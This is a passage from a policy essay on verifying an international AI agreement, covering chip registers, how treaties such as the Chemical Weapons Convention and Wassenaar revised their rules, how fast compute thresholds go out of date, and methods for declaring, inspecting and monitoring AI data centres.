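Export controls are a hard test for chip tracking, because people in China who hold restricted chips gain from hiding them and Chinese officials have no duty to look for them. An agreement that included China would change both conditions. Keeping an unregistered chip could be an offence under Chinese law as well as American law. Owners would also have reasons to register if, for instance, only registered chips qualified for repairs and software updates. Most of the world's AI chips would be easy to register, because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

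Location checks would also be easier to accept. An international monitor could run the servers, and engineers from both countries could examine the software to confirm that it only measured delay.

For the first inventory, Chinese owners would have to declare smuggled chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, and few would do so unless the United States promised not to punish them. Without that amnesty, the register would be incomplete from the start, as Syria's chemical weapons declaration was. China would also have to disclose how many chips Huawei makes, which the United States is eager to learn. Incentives for owners help little if China's government itself is cheating. It could order a domestic factory to leave some of its chips off the register, and no foreign sales record would reveal them.

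How much the missing chips matter depends on the agreement's compute threshold. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be enough for 66 sites like the one in the earlier example, each able to reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. With that many chips missing, a register could not be used to verify a promise to report every run of that size. At a threshold of 10^27 operations, the same site would need about eight years. To finish in 100 days, a violator would have to gather about 290,000 unregistered chips in one place and supply them with about 400 megawatts, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei site it found by satellite.

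## How the rules were changed when technology moved

A high compute threshold would be useful only until developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation, so an AI agreement would need a way to revise its rules. Human rights committees keep old treaties current by reinterpreting them. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with lists of chemicals that its members can change by vote. Export-control regimes revise their lists by consensus.

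The table gives the time that five changes took. The starting points aren't strictly comparable, since some are events and others are discussions.

| Change | Start | End | Time | Who could have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on racial profiling by algorithm | 2017, committee discussion | November 2020 | About 3 years | No government |
| Guidance on children's rights online | September 2014, public discussion | March 2021 | 6.5 years | No government |
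| Novichok agents added to the chemical schedules | March 2018, Salisbury attack | June 2020 | 27 months | More than a third of the states voting |
| Decision against aerosolised sedatives in policing | October 2002, Moscow theatre siege | December 2021 | 19 years | More than a third of the states voting |
| Repair of export controls on hacking tools | December 2013, original controls | December 2017 | 4 years | Any member |

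### New readings of old treaties

Human rights committees publish general comments, which explain what a treaty requires in a particular area. (The racial discrimination committee calls these "general recommendations".) Each committee's expert members ask for feedback on a draft and then adopt the text themselves, so no government has to vote for it or ratify it.

The racial discrimination convention dates from 1965. Its committee discussed racial profiling in 2017, and in November 2020 it adopted General Recommendation No. 36, which applies the convention to police software as well as to ordinary stops and searches. The committee worried about a feedback loop. If police have made too many arrests in one neighbourhood and use software trained on the arrest records, they will send more officers there and make more arrests, which will seem to confirm the software's prediction. The committee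 recommended that governments assess such systems before using them, disclose how they work, and consider a trial period under independent supervision.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child took more than six years to go from discussing digital media to issuing guidance on it. It held a public discussion in September 2014, began consulting on a general comment in 2019, and published General Comment No. 25 in March 2021, after hearing from about 700 children. The comment calls on states to outlaw the profiling of children for commercial purposes. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, does not mention computers, so the committee had to derive this from broader rights such as privacy.

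Both documents came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They still apply to it, because neither depends on a particular technique.

General comments do not bind governments. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations. But in February 2021 the court declined to follow the racial discrimination committee, which had read its convention as covering some distinctions based on current nationality. In practice, a general comment matters mostly because it shows governments what the committee will ask at their next review, which may be many years away.

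This method could help with commitment D, the promise to refrain from a prohibited use. For instance, a committee could clarify whether humans are "involved" in a military decision if an officer has twenty seconds to approve a target that software has picked. The method would be a poor way to update commitment A, because developers need an exact number there and a committee could hardly derive one from a treaty's general wording.

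### Adding Novichok agents to the schedules

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the general purpose criterion, which covers listed and unlisted chemicals alike. The article also requires the types and quantities of a toxic chemical to fit its permitted purpose, which makes the ban easier to apply. If a government has made ten tonnes of nerve agent, for example, it is hard to believe that the agent is for testing gas masks.

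Novichok agents were not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in March 2018, but their use in Salisbury was already a breach of the convention. Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 amendment* explains that listing them brought them under the convention's declaration and verification rules, which are especially strict for Schedule 1.

Changing the main text of the convention is nearly impossible, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. The schedules have an easier procedure. A state proposes a change, the Director-General evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a state objects, the Conference votes on it. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

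The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of Novichok agents on 16 October 2018, seven months after the attack. The Council backed the proposal on 14 January 2019, but one state objected, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia had also proposed listing other chemicals, and it revised its text after talks with the three Western sponsors, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia first opposed the Western proposal and changed its position after other states accepted the revised Russian one. The Conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

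Without the objection, the Western proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, eight months earlier than it did. The delay was fairly modest, given that the objecting state was probably the one other governments blamed for the attack.

According to Chemistry World, these were the first chemicals that members had added since the convention took effect in 1997. Most of the new entries cover a family of molecules that share a skeleton with interchangeable parts, so a chemist can't evade them by slightly altering one molecule. A poisoner can still use a chemical outside these families, such as epibatidine, which five governments say killed Alexei Navalny.

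### The dispute over "law enforcement"

The convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. More than 120 hostages died. This raised the question of whether the exception for law enforcement covered such a use.

In 2018, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board found on technical grounds that chemicals acting on the central nervous system are not riot control agents, whose effects are usually limited to temporary irritation. These chemicals also have a very small safety margin when used as an aerosol. The spray spreads unevenly and people react differently, so a dose that quickly puts one person to sleep may kill another.

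On 1 December 2021 the Conference decided that aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement. Switzerland (2022) regretted that consensus was out of reach and asked for a roll-call vote. The decision passed by 85 to 10, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The 85 supporters made up 89 percent of the votes for or against, but only 44 percent of the 193 members.

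Russia's representative, Alexander Shulgin, said that the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He told TASS that there are about 10,000 such substances, with uses in medicine, farming and other fields. His point about vagueness is weak, because the decision covers only the use of aerosols in law enforcement and does not affect other permitted uses. His legal objection is more serious, because the decision is an "understanding" of the existing text, and a state that voted against it can argue that its opponents amended the convention without using the amendment procedure. The vote probably gave governments more reason not to repeat what happened in Moscow, but it did not settle the disagreement with Russia.

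The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) also provides for its own review. It states that the understanding depends on current science, and it tasks the Scientific Advisory Board with continuing to watch for developments. An AI agreement could easily include a similar clause.

### The Scientific Advisory Board's report on AI

The OPCW's Director-General appoints the 25 independent experts on the Scientific Advisory Board. The board gives governments a common set of technical facts to argue from, but it can't change the rules. For larger subjects it sets up temporary working groups with outside members.

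The Board's 2018 report already had a section on AI and related fields. The Director-General announced a working group on AI in July 2024. Its 15 members, from 14 countries, worked throughout 2025 and heard 26 presentations. The OPCW published their findings as *Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026.

The working group found that AI is weakening two of the barriers to making chemical weapons: the need for expertise and the need for a laboratory. Making a nerve agent used to take years of practical experience, but software can now suggest a sequence of reactions, the ingredients and the conditions. Some of this software is freely available, with no check on who uses it. Customers of a "cloud laboratory" send instructions over the internet, and the provider's robots do the chemistry. The group cites a study by the research organisation RAND that identified 15 providers. A monitor who looks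 for suspicious purchases could miss these customers, because they may never buy chemicals or equipment themselves.

AI also makes the schedules easier to evade. The group cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules. It produced tens of thousands that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. Nobody made these molecules, and many might be impossible to produce or less poisonous than predicted. But the group says that thousands of potential relatives of known agents lie outside current controls, and that AI might also find ways to make listed agents from unlisted ingredients.

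The general purpose criterion already bans all of these as weapons, so the gap is in detection. The group recommends that OPCW staff use the same kind of software to search for dangerous molecules and production routes before others do. It also recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers, using an AI system to help staff process declarations, and listing warning signs of misuse, such as unusual queries to synthesis software.

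None of the group's 16 recommendations is for governments to change a schedule or a threshold. The group also notes that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The report is cautious, given that Carolyn Browne, the head of verification, had told the group at its first meeting about concerns over whether a system based on schedules could stay effective. She said the convention's long-term effectiveness depends on whether its members are willing to adapt it (OPCW). The Board has given its advice, and any change to the rules is now up to governments.

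### How export controls caught the wrong people

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on "intrusion software", meaning software that gets around a computer's defences to steal data or take control. European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, including Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya, and the members wanted to stop such sales.

The drafters controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, along with the "technology" for developing it. They left out the software itself, because controlling it would have made every victim of a virus a potential exporter. But "technology" in export law includes technical knowledge. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and that code can meet the definition of intrusion software. Explaining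 it to the program's maker in another country could then count as exporting controlled technology, and might require a licence.

Security researchers objected strongly when the United States proposed rules in May 2015 to carry out the controls. The Commerce Department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to keep fixing flaws in its products. That September, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty about Japan's version of the rules.

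The US government shelved its proposal and went back to Wassenaar, with security researchers on its delegation. The members made only minor changes at the 2016 meeting. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. The United States put its rules into force in March 2022, more than eight years after it had agreed to the controls.

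The delay came mostly from drafting the text without the people it would affect. The same could easily happen with AI. Evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities under commitment B have to write prompts and tools that draw out those capabilities, and a carelessly drafted ban on spreading such material would affect them first.

### Deadlock and parallel controls

The members could fix the intrusion software controls because they all wanted to. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, consensus on important new technology has been much harder to reach. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting the controls themselves. Britain, France, Spain, Japan and the Netherlands were among the first to introduce national controls on items such as quantum computers and equipment for making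 advanced chips. The United States followed in September 2024, with easier licensing for countries that had similar controls. The EU added the missing items to its common list in 2025.

The deadlock is only partial, because members could still agree on goods that none of them cared much about. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates to the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer matter to armed forces.

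By late 2024 the United States and its allies were discussing a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Parallel controls are quicker than consensus, and they work tolerably well when the countries adopting them make nearly all of the goods. They work less well for sharing information, because countries with different lists don't refuse the same sales and so have fewer refusals to tell one another about. This route would also be of no use for an AI agreement whose main purpose was to bind both the United States and China, since either could be the member that the others wanted to leave out.

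### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

Suppose an AI agreement sets the threshold in commitment A at 10^26 operations. California's law on advanced AI uses the same figure, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Suppose also that revising it takes 27 months, or 2.25 years, as it did for Novichok. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a threshold that still caught the same capability would be

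new threshold = old threshold ÷ r^2.25

If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need 10^26 ÷ 3^2.25, or about 8 × 10^24, after 2.25 years. By the time the revision took effect, developers could therefore train a model as capable as those the drafters had in mind with about a twelfth of the computation, and they would not have to notify anyone.

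The newest source for the rate is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which pools four estimates. One is a 3.22-fold improvement a year, with a 90 percent range of 1.54 to 6.75. It is based on the falling price of running freely downloadable models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This measures running costs, but the paper finds that it is close to the rate for training. At 3.22-fold a year, the threshold should fall to about 7 × 10^24, with a range of 1.4 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^25.

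Other estimates vary enormously.

| Source | Yearly fall in computation needed | Where 10^26 should stand after 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.22-fold | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 |

The highest figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. For each level of capability, the paper tracks the smallest training run that has reached that level so far and measures how quickly this minimum falls. A monitor worried about any developer catching up would want to know this rate. But the overall figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and such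 trend lines are often based on only a handful of models.

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho gives an 80 percent range from 2 to 50 and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and models can do better on a test without becoming more useful. Ho's guess is higher than most partly because he includes the later stages of training, which many estimates leave out. He also thinks much of the gain comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms.

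The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which finds that two innovations may account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's description of the results, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If so, part of the measured progress came from developers building bigger models, and a small developer on a fixed budget would have gained less each year. A threshold that fell at a constant yearly rate could then come down too fast. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the 2.23-fold figure is extrapolated to 10^23.

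A rate of about threefold seems reasonable for a drafter to assume, though the true rate is more likely to be higher than much lower. Even threefold is fast compared with the treaties, given that the chemical schedules went 22 years without an addition.

Lowering the threshold also makes monitoring harder. At the speed in the earlier example, a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3.22-fold a year, a site with 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after about four years, or after two if it fell tenfold a year. There are many more sites of that size, and they are easier to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that monitoring by compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued unchecked, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous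 model.

Some gains in capability don't show up in a count of training operations. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question, or have it generate many answers and pick the best. None of the existing threshold rules compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches an obligation to computation used after training. Developers can also adapt an existing model to a new task, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

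### Who may move the threshold

The European Union planned for this problem. Its AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). This process is several times faster than the Novichok procedure.

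But the Commission has to be willing to use its power to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If tens of models exceed 10^25 operations, a regulator who wants to concentrate on the few most advanced should raise it. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should lower it as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves 3.22-fold a year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the act, would take about 3 × 10^23 in December 2026. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 as a rough test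 of whether a model is general-purpose, so a threshold near that level would cover a great many ordinary models. An AI agreement would have to specify which purpose its threshold serves, or its members would argue about every revision.

American states have left themselves less room to update their rules. While California was preparing its policy, LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that laws tend to omit provisions for updating unless somebody champions them (LawAI). California's 2025 law requires a state department to recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York's law at first covered models distilled from stronger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed that provision, the Center for Data Innovation reports, although distillation is one of the easiest ways to stay under a threshold.

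### A broad standard or a clear number

A clear number lets developers know before they start training whether they have to notify anyone, and a monitor can compare the notification with the chips at the site. With a broad standard, such as "any model that could substantially help someone build a weapon", a developer may not know whether the rule applies until it has trained and tested the model. Rival governments would also dispute the answer, much as they disputed the meaning of "law enforcement". But a broad standard would still cover a dangerous model trained with very little computation.

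The best arrangement probably uses both a numerical threshold to select who is scrutinized and a general standard to define what is forbidden. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, which is roughly how the OPCW uses its schedules. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it, and lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no such risk. Designation would be harder in an agreement between rivals, because each would suspect the other of using it against successful companies.

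The default also matters. Under the Novichok procedure, a change goes through if nobody objects, whereas at Wassenaar nothing changes unless everybody agrees. An AI agreement could go further and lower its threshold automatically each year, at a rate estimated by a scientific board, unless two thirds of the members voted to stop it. A member that wanted to weaken the rule would then have to win a vote rather than block one. The board would have to start cautiously, because the highest and lowest estimates in the table lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of about 1,600 after 27 months.

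## Declaring and inspecting AI data centres

Developers could ignore even a well-chosen threshold unless someone could check their training runs against it. Checks on commitment A, the promise to notify large runs, could follow the routine used for chemical weapons, in which governments declare their sites, the monitor compares the declarations with other records, and inspectors visit. AI needs a further step, because a chip used for an undeclared training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

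A government could do undeclared work in a data centre that the monitor knows about, or build one without the monitor's knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats these as separate problems, and a method that works well on one can be useless on the other.

| Step | What exists | What needs development | What a rival would learn |
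|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Company and customs records, but no international register | Common definitions and a legal duty to report | Where the data centres are and how powerful each one is |
| Compare with other evidence | Sales records, satellite images, some electricity data | Access to utilities' records; ways to find small sites | How many chips a country makes and buys |
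| Count chips on site | Serial numbers, seals, cameras | Inspection rules; chip keys that a state cannot extract | Layout, cooling and network design |
| Check what the chips compute | Experiments and designs | Sealed records at full scale, tamper-proof devices, a data centre that both sides trust | Possibly code, training data and the model itself |

### Declarations and outside records

A useful declaration would give each site's address, owner and power supply, and the type and serial number of every AI chip. Owners would update it whenever they sold or moved chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that such a register would take less than a year to set up, given the political will. They prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while the world has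 tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to hold AI chips.

A monitor would start with a fairly good idea, from sales records, of who owns the world's AI chips, but a poor idea of where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, can be traced to the company that owns them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for just 15 percent, though it was looking only for large sites.

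Electricity use gives a rough check on a declared site. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts around the clock, so a site that declares 5,000 and uses 10 megawatts would need to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, because other businesses also use a lot of power day and night. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A monitor can therefore use electricity records to decide which sites to ask about, but not to prove that a site is hiding chips.

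The declaration would be sensitive, because an adversary could use a list of a country's largest data centres to choose targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) advises governments to build AI data centres away from other secret facilities, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing those facilities. For armed forces, it suggests research on data centres in containers, which a government could move to an undisclosed place while monitoring continued. This would keep the location secret, but the monitor would have to rely on its sensors because it could not visit at will.

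### Counting the chips

Suppose that a site declares 100,000 chips and that 1,000 of them, or 1 percent, are missing. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips. Each choice has a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is there, so the chance that 300 choices reveal at least one gap is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or 95 percent. This is the formula used earlier for repeated visits to chemical plants. At five minutes a chip, the whole check would take one team 25 hours.

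The total number of chips hardly affects this result. If 1 percent of a million chips were missing, 300 checks would again detect the shortfall with about 95 percent probability. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. The monitor should therefore decide how many missing chips it can tolerate and calculate the sample size from that. To detect 1,000 missing chips among a million with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check about 3,000. The IAEA similarly bases its targets for nuclear material on the amount a state would need for a bomb, which it takes to be 8 kilograms for plutonium.

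A chip may be missing for innocent reasons, such as failure or repair, so inspectors would ask for the paperwork and draw another sample. They would also have to check that the object in the rack is the declared chip and not a dummy with the right label. The chip could prove its identity by signing a random number with its secret key, as in the location checks described earlier. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-equipped state, so until more secure ones exist, inspectors might also have to open some servers.

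A government could move chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors. Cameras and guarded exits would make this harder, and arms control offers a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A tray of chips is much smaller than a missile, so inspectors at a data centre would have to open many more boxes.

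Counting would reveal relatively little, because inspectors don't need to see any screens and managed access would let the host cover cables and equipment that show how it connects its chips.

Inspectors draw their sample from the government's own list, as they do in routine chemical inspections, so they learn nothing about hidden sites, however carefully they count. A country could pass every count and still have another 50,000 chips hidden underground.

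### Sites that are not on the list

The IAEA had this problem in Iraq. Before 1991 its inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and reported that none had been diverted. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a research centre the IAEA had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that requires states to declare much more and lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have since brought it into force. Iran had not accepted it in 2002, when an exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz.

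An AI agreement would need the same right to look beyond the list of declared sites from the beginning, along with satellite images, intelligence and informants to help inspectors decide where to look. Inspectors would have no equivalent of the swabs that pick up uranium particles, which can stay in a building for years. An empty hall that once held AI chips contains only power lines and cooling pipes, which show at most how many chips it could have run.

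Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as compute thresholds come down. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The evidence for the limit is thin, as it comes mainly from one piece of image-recognition software that found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones.

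So a site near the limit of what satellites can find could exceed a threshold of 10^25 operations in a month, or one of 10^26 in under ten months. These figures also assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to do so, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data centre inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100s if a government took such measures.

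Controlling new chips is probably the best protection. If every new chip went from the factory to a declared site, a cheater would have only the chips it had hidden before the agreement began. Those would wear out and fall behind newer chips, though better algorithms would partly make up for this. But the plan requires inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

### Checking what the chips compute

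The monitor doesn't need to know what every chip did every second. It needs to know that too little time is left over for an undeclared run. At the speed in the earlier example, a run of 10^25 operations takes

10,000 chips × 2.5 million seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. To rule out an undeclared run of that size, the monitor would have to confirm what the chips were doing for at least 92 percent of those hours. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would have to confirm more than 99 percent, because the same run would be a much smaller part of the total. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting, and it depends on logs that the operator can't alter without detection.

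Developers could be prevented from rewriting their training records later if they sent the monitor hashes of those records during training. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one number gives a different one, but nobody can practically reconstruct a large file from its hash. During a training run, the developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and send the monitor a hash of each copy, along with hashes of the code and data used in between. The monitor would learn almost nothing about the model from the hashes, but could use them to check whether files the developer presented later had been changed.

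Months later, the monitor could pick some of these intervals at random. The developer would deliver the saved copy from the start of each interval, with the code and data, to a data centre that both sides trust. Computers there would check the files against the hashes, repeat that part of the training, and report only whether the result matched the next saved copy. Repeating 1 percent of a training run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 chips about three days.

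Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time they repeat a calculation, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and a cheater might hide something in them. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data that a developer has designed to fool the rerun, but no reliable tests exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (the feasibility study cited earlier) rates sealed snapshots as still requiring research. Nobody has built the shared data centre, which would be an obvious target for spies because it would hold both countries' most valuable models.

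A successful rerun also leaves open whether the chips did other work. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all the data entering or leaving a data centre and sends only the hashes to the monitor. The device also scrambles the timing and spare fields of each message, where an operator could hide information. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything the monitor receives, so neither side has to trust a processor the other built. The monitor can then demand the original data behind any hash. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random demands would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one.

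The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building without leaving a record, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little compared with the cost of a data centre.

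Limits on the network are another option, and they don't require access to anyone's code. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange corrections to it. Answering a text question takes far fewer chips and sends only a few words out. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the wiring. At the speed in the earlier example, one group working alone would need

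10^25 ÷ (128 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 195 million seconds

or about six years, to reach 10^25 operations. The limits would suit sites that only serve customers, though they might be too tight for images and video. Sites that do train large models would need sealed records instead.

Measuring electricity inside the data centre could support these methods but not replace them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that a single chip drew during permitted work and used software to flag anything that looked different. The software caught nearly all the hidden training, including training disguised in several ways, but it could miss hidden training if the operator had slipped some training into the original recordings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter could miss a great deal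 of computation, because the operator controls how much energy each operation uses. Rerunning the declared work to see how much power it should take reduced the uncertainty considerably.

Power monitoring can also produce false positives. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five workloads that involved no training but that every classifier in the test labelled as training. One was a stream of customer requests that arrived in regular bursts.

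### How ready the methods are

Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and the Oxford report all survey the whole range of methods. Their conclusions differ in large part because they make different assumptions about how clever and determined a cheater will be.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation they need. Governments can use satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence with little or no help from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need that state's consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need new rules for chip makers and the most research. For each method, the study gives a precedent and a way to evade it, but it doesn't estimate how often the method would catch a violator.

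Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want verification to make a prohibited training run take at least 100 times as long. The vast majority of their methods need years of research to meet that standard, though they think inspectors with enough access could often substitute for the missing technology. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 update of their paper, notes a growing market for chips specialised in running models and warns that a determined state might still manage to train models on these chips.

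Harack and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from more pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that the agreement may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules for data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect that monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months to design and install. New security features inside the chips would take years, and a rival would find it very hard to confirm that they contained nothing else.

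The assumption about small data centres matters most because network limits depend on training needing fast connections between many chips. If Harack and colleagues are right to assume that training soon won't need them, the limits will lose much of their value. Their own plan relies on sealed records and a neutral data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Nobody knows how far distributed training will advance, so a system that depends on only one of these methods would be unwise.

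These studies all consider verification achievable, but their agreement is somewhat less reassuring than it seems because they are not independent. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND paper, and Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for suggestions. The studies also predate the 2026 experiments on power readings. The results of those experiments fit the RAND paper's warning that states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until there is much more progress. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence could start sooner, but they can't say how well these would work.

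### An inspectorate with automatic triggers

Interest in an international body is growing. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and raised the possibility of international oversight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined how such a body might work in an analysis that Uppsala University published in June 2026. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, 95 percent of the mechanisms had the countries inspect each other, and 4.9 percent used inspectors from an international institution. In treaties with more members, 47.4 percent used inspectors from an institution. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times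 as often as countries did when inspecting each other.

These percentages are based on small numbers. If they cover all 99 mechanisms, the only split that fits is 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, 3 of which used institutional inspectors, and 38 in larger treaties, 18 of which did. More than half of the mechanisms in larger treaties therefore did not use them. The data show that institutional inspectors are a normal choice for a treaty with many members, but they do not show that such inspectors catch more violations. They also suggest that an agreement between only the United States and China would probably have the two countries inspect each other.

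Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with three layers. A permanent network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and follow up on anomalies and requests from member states. Finally, certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

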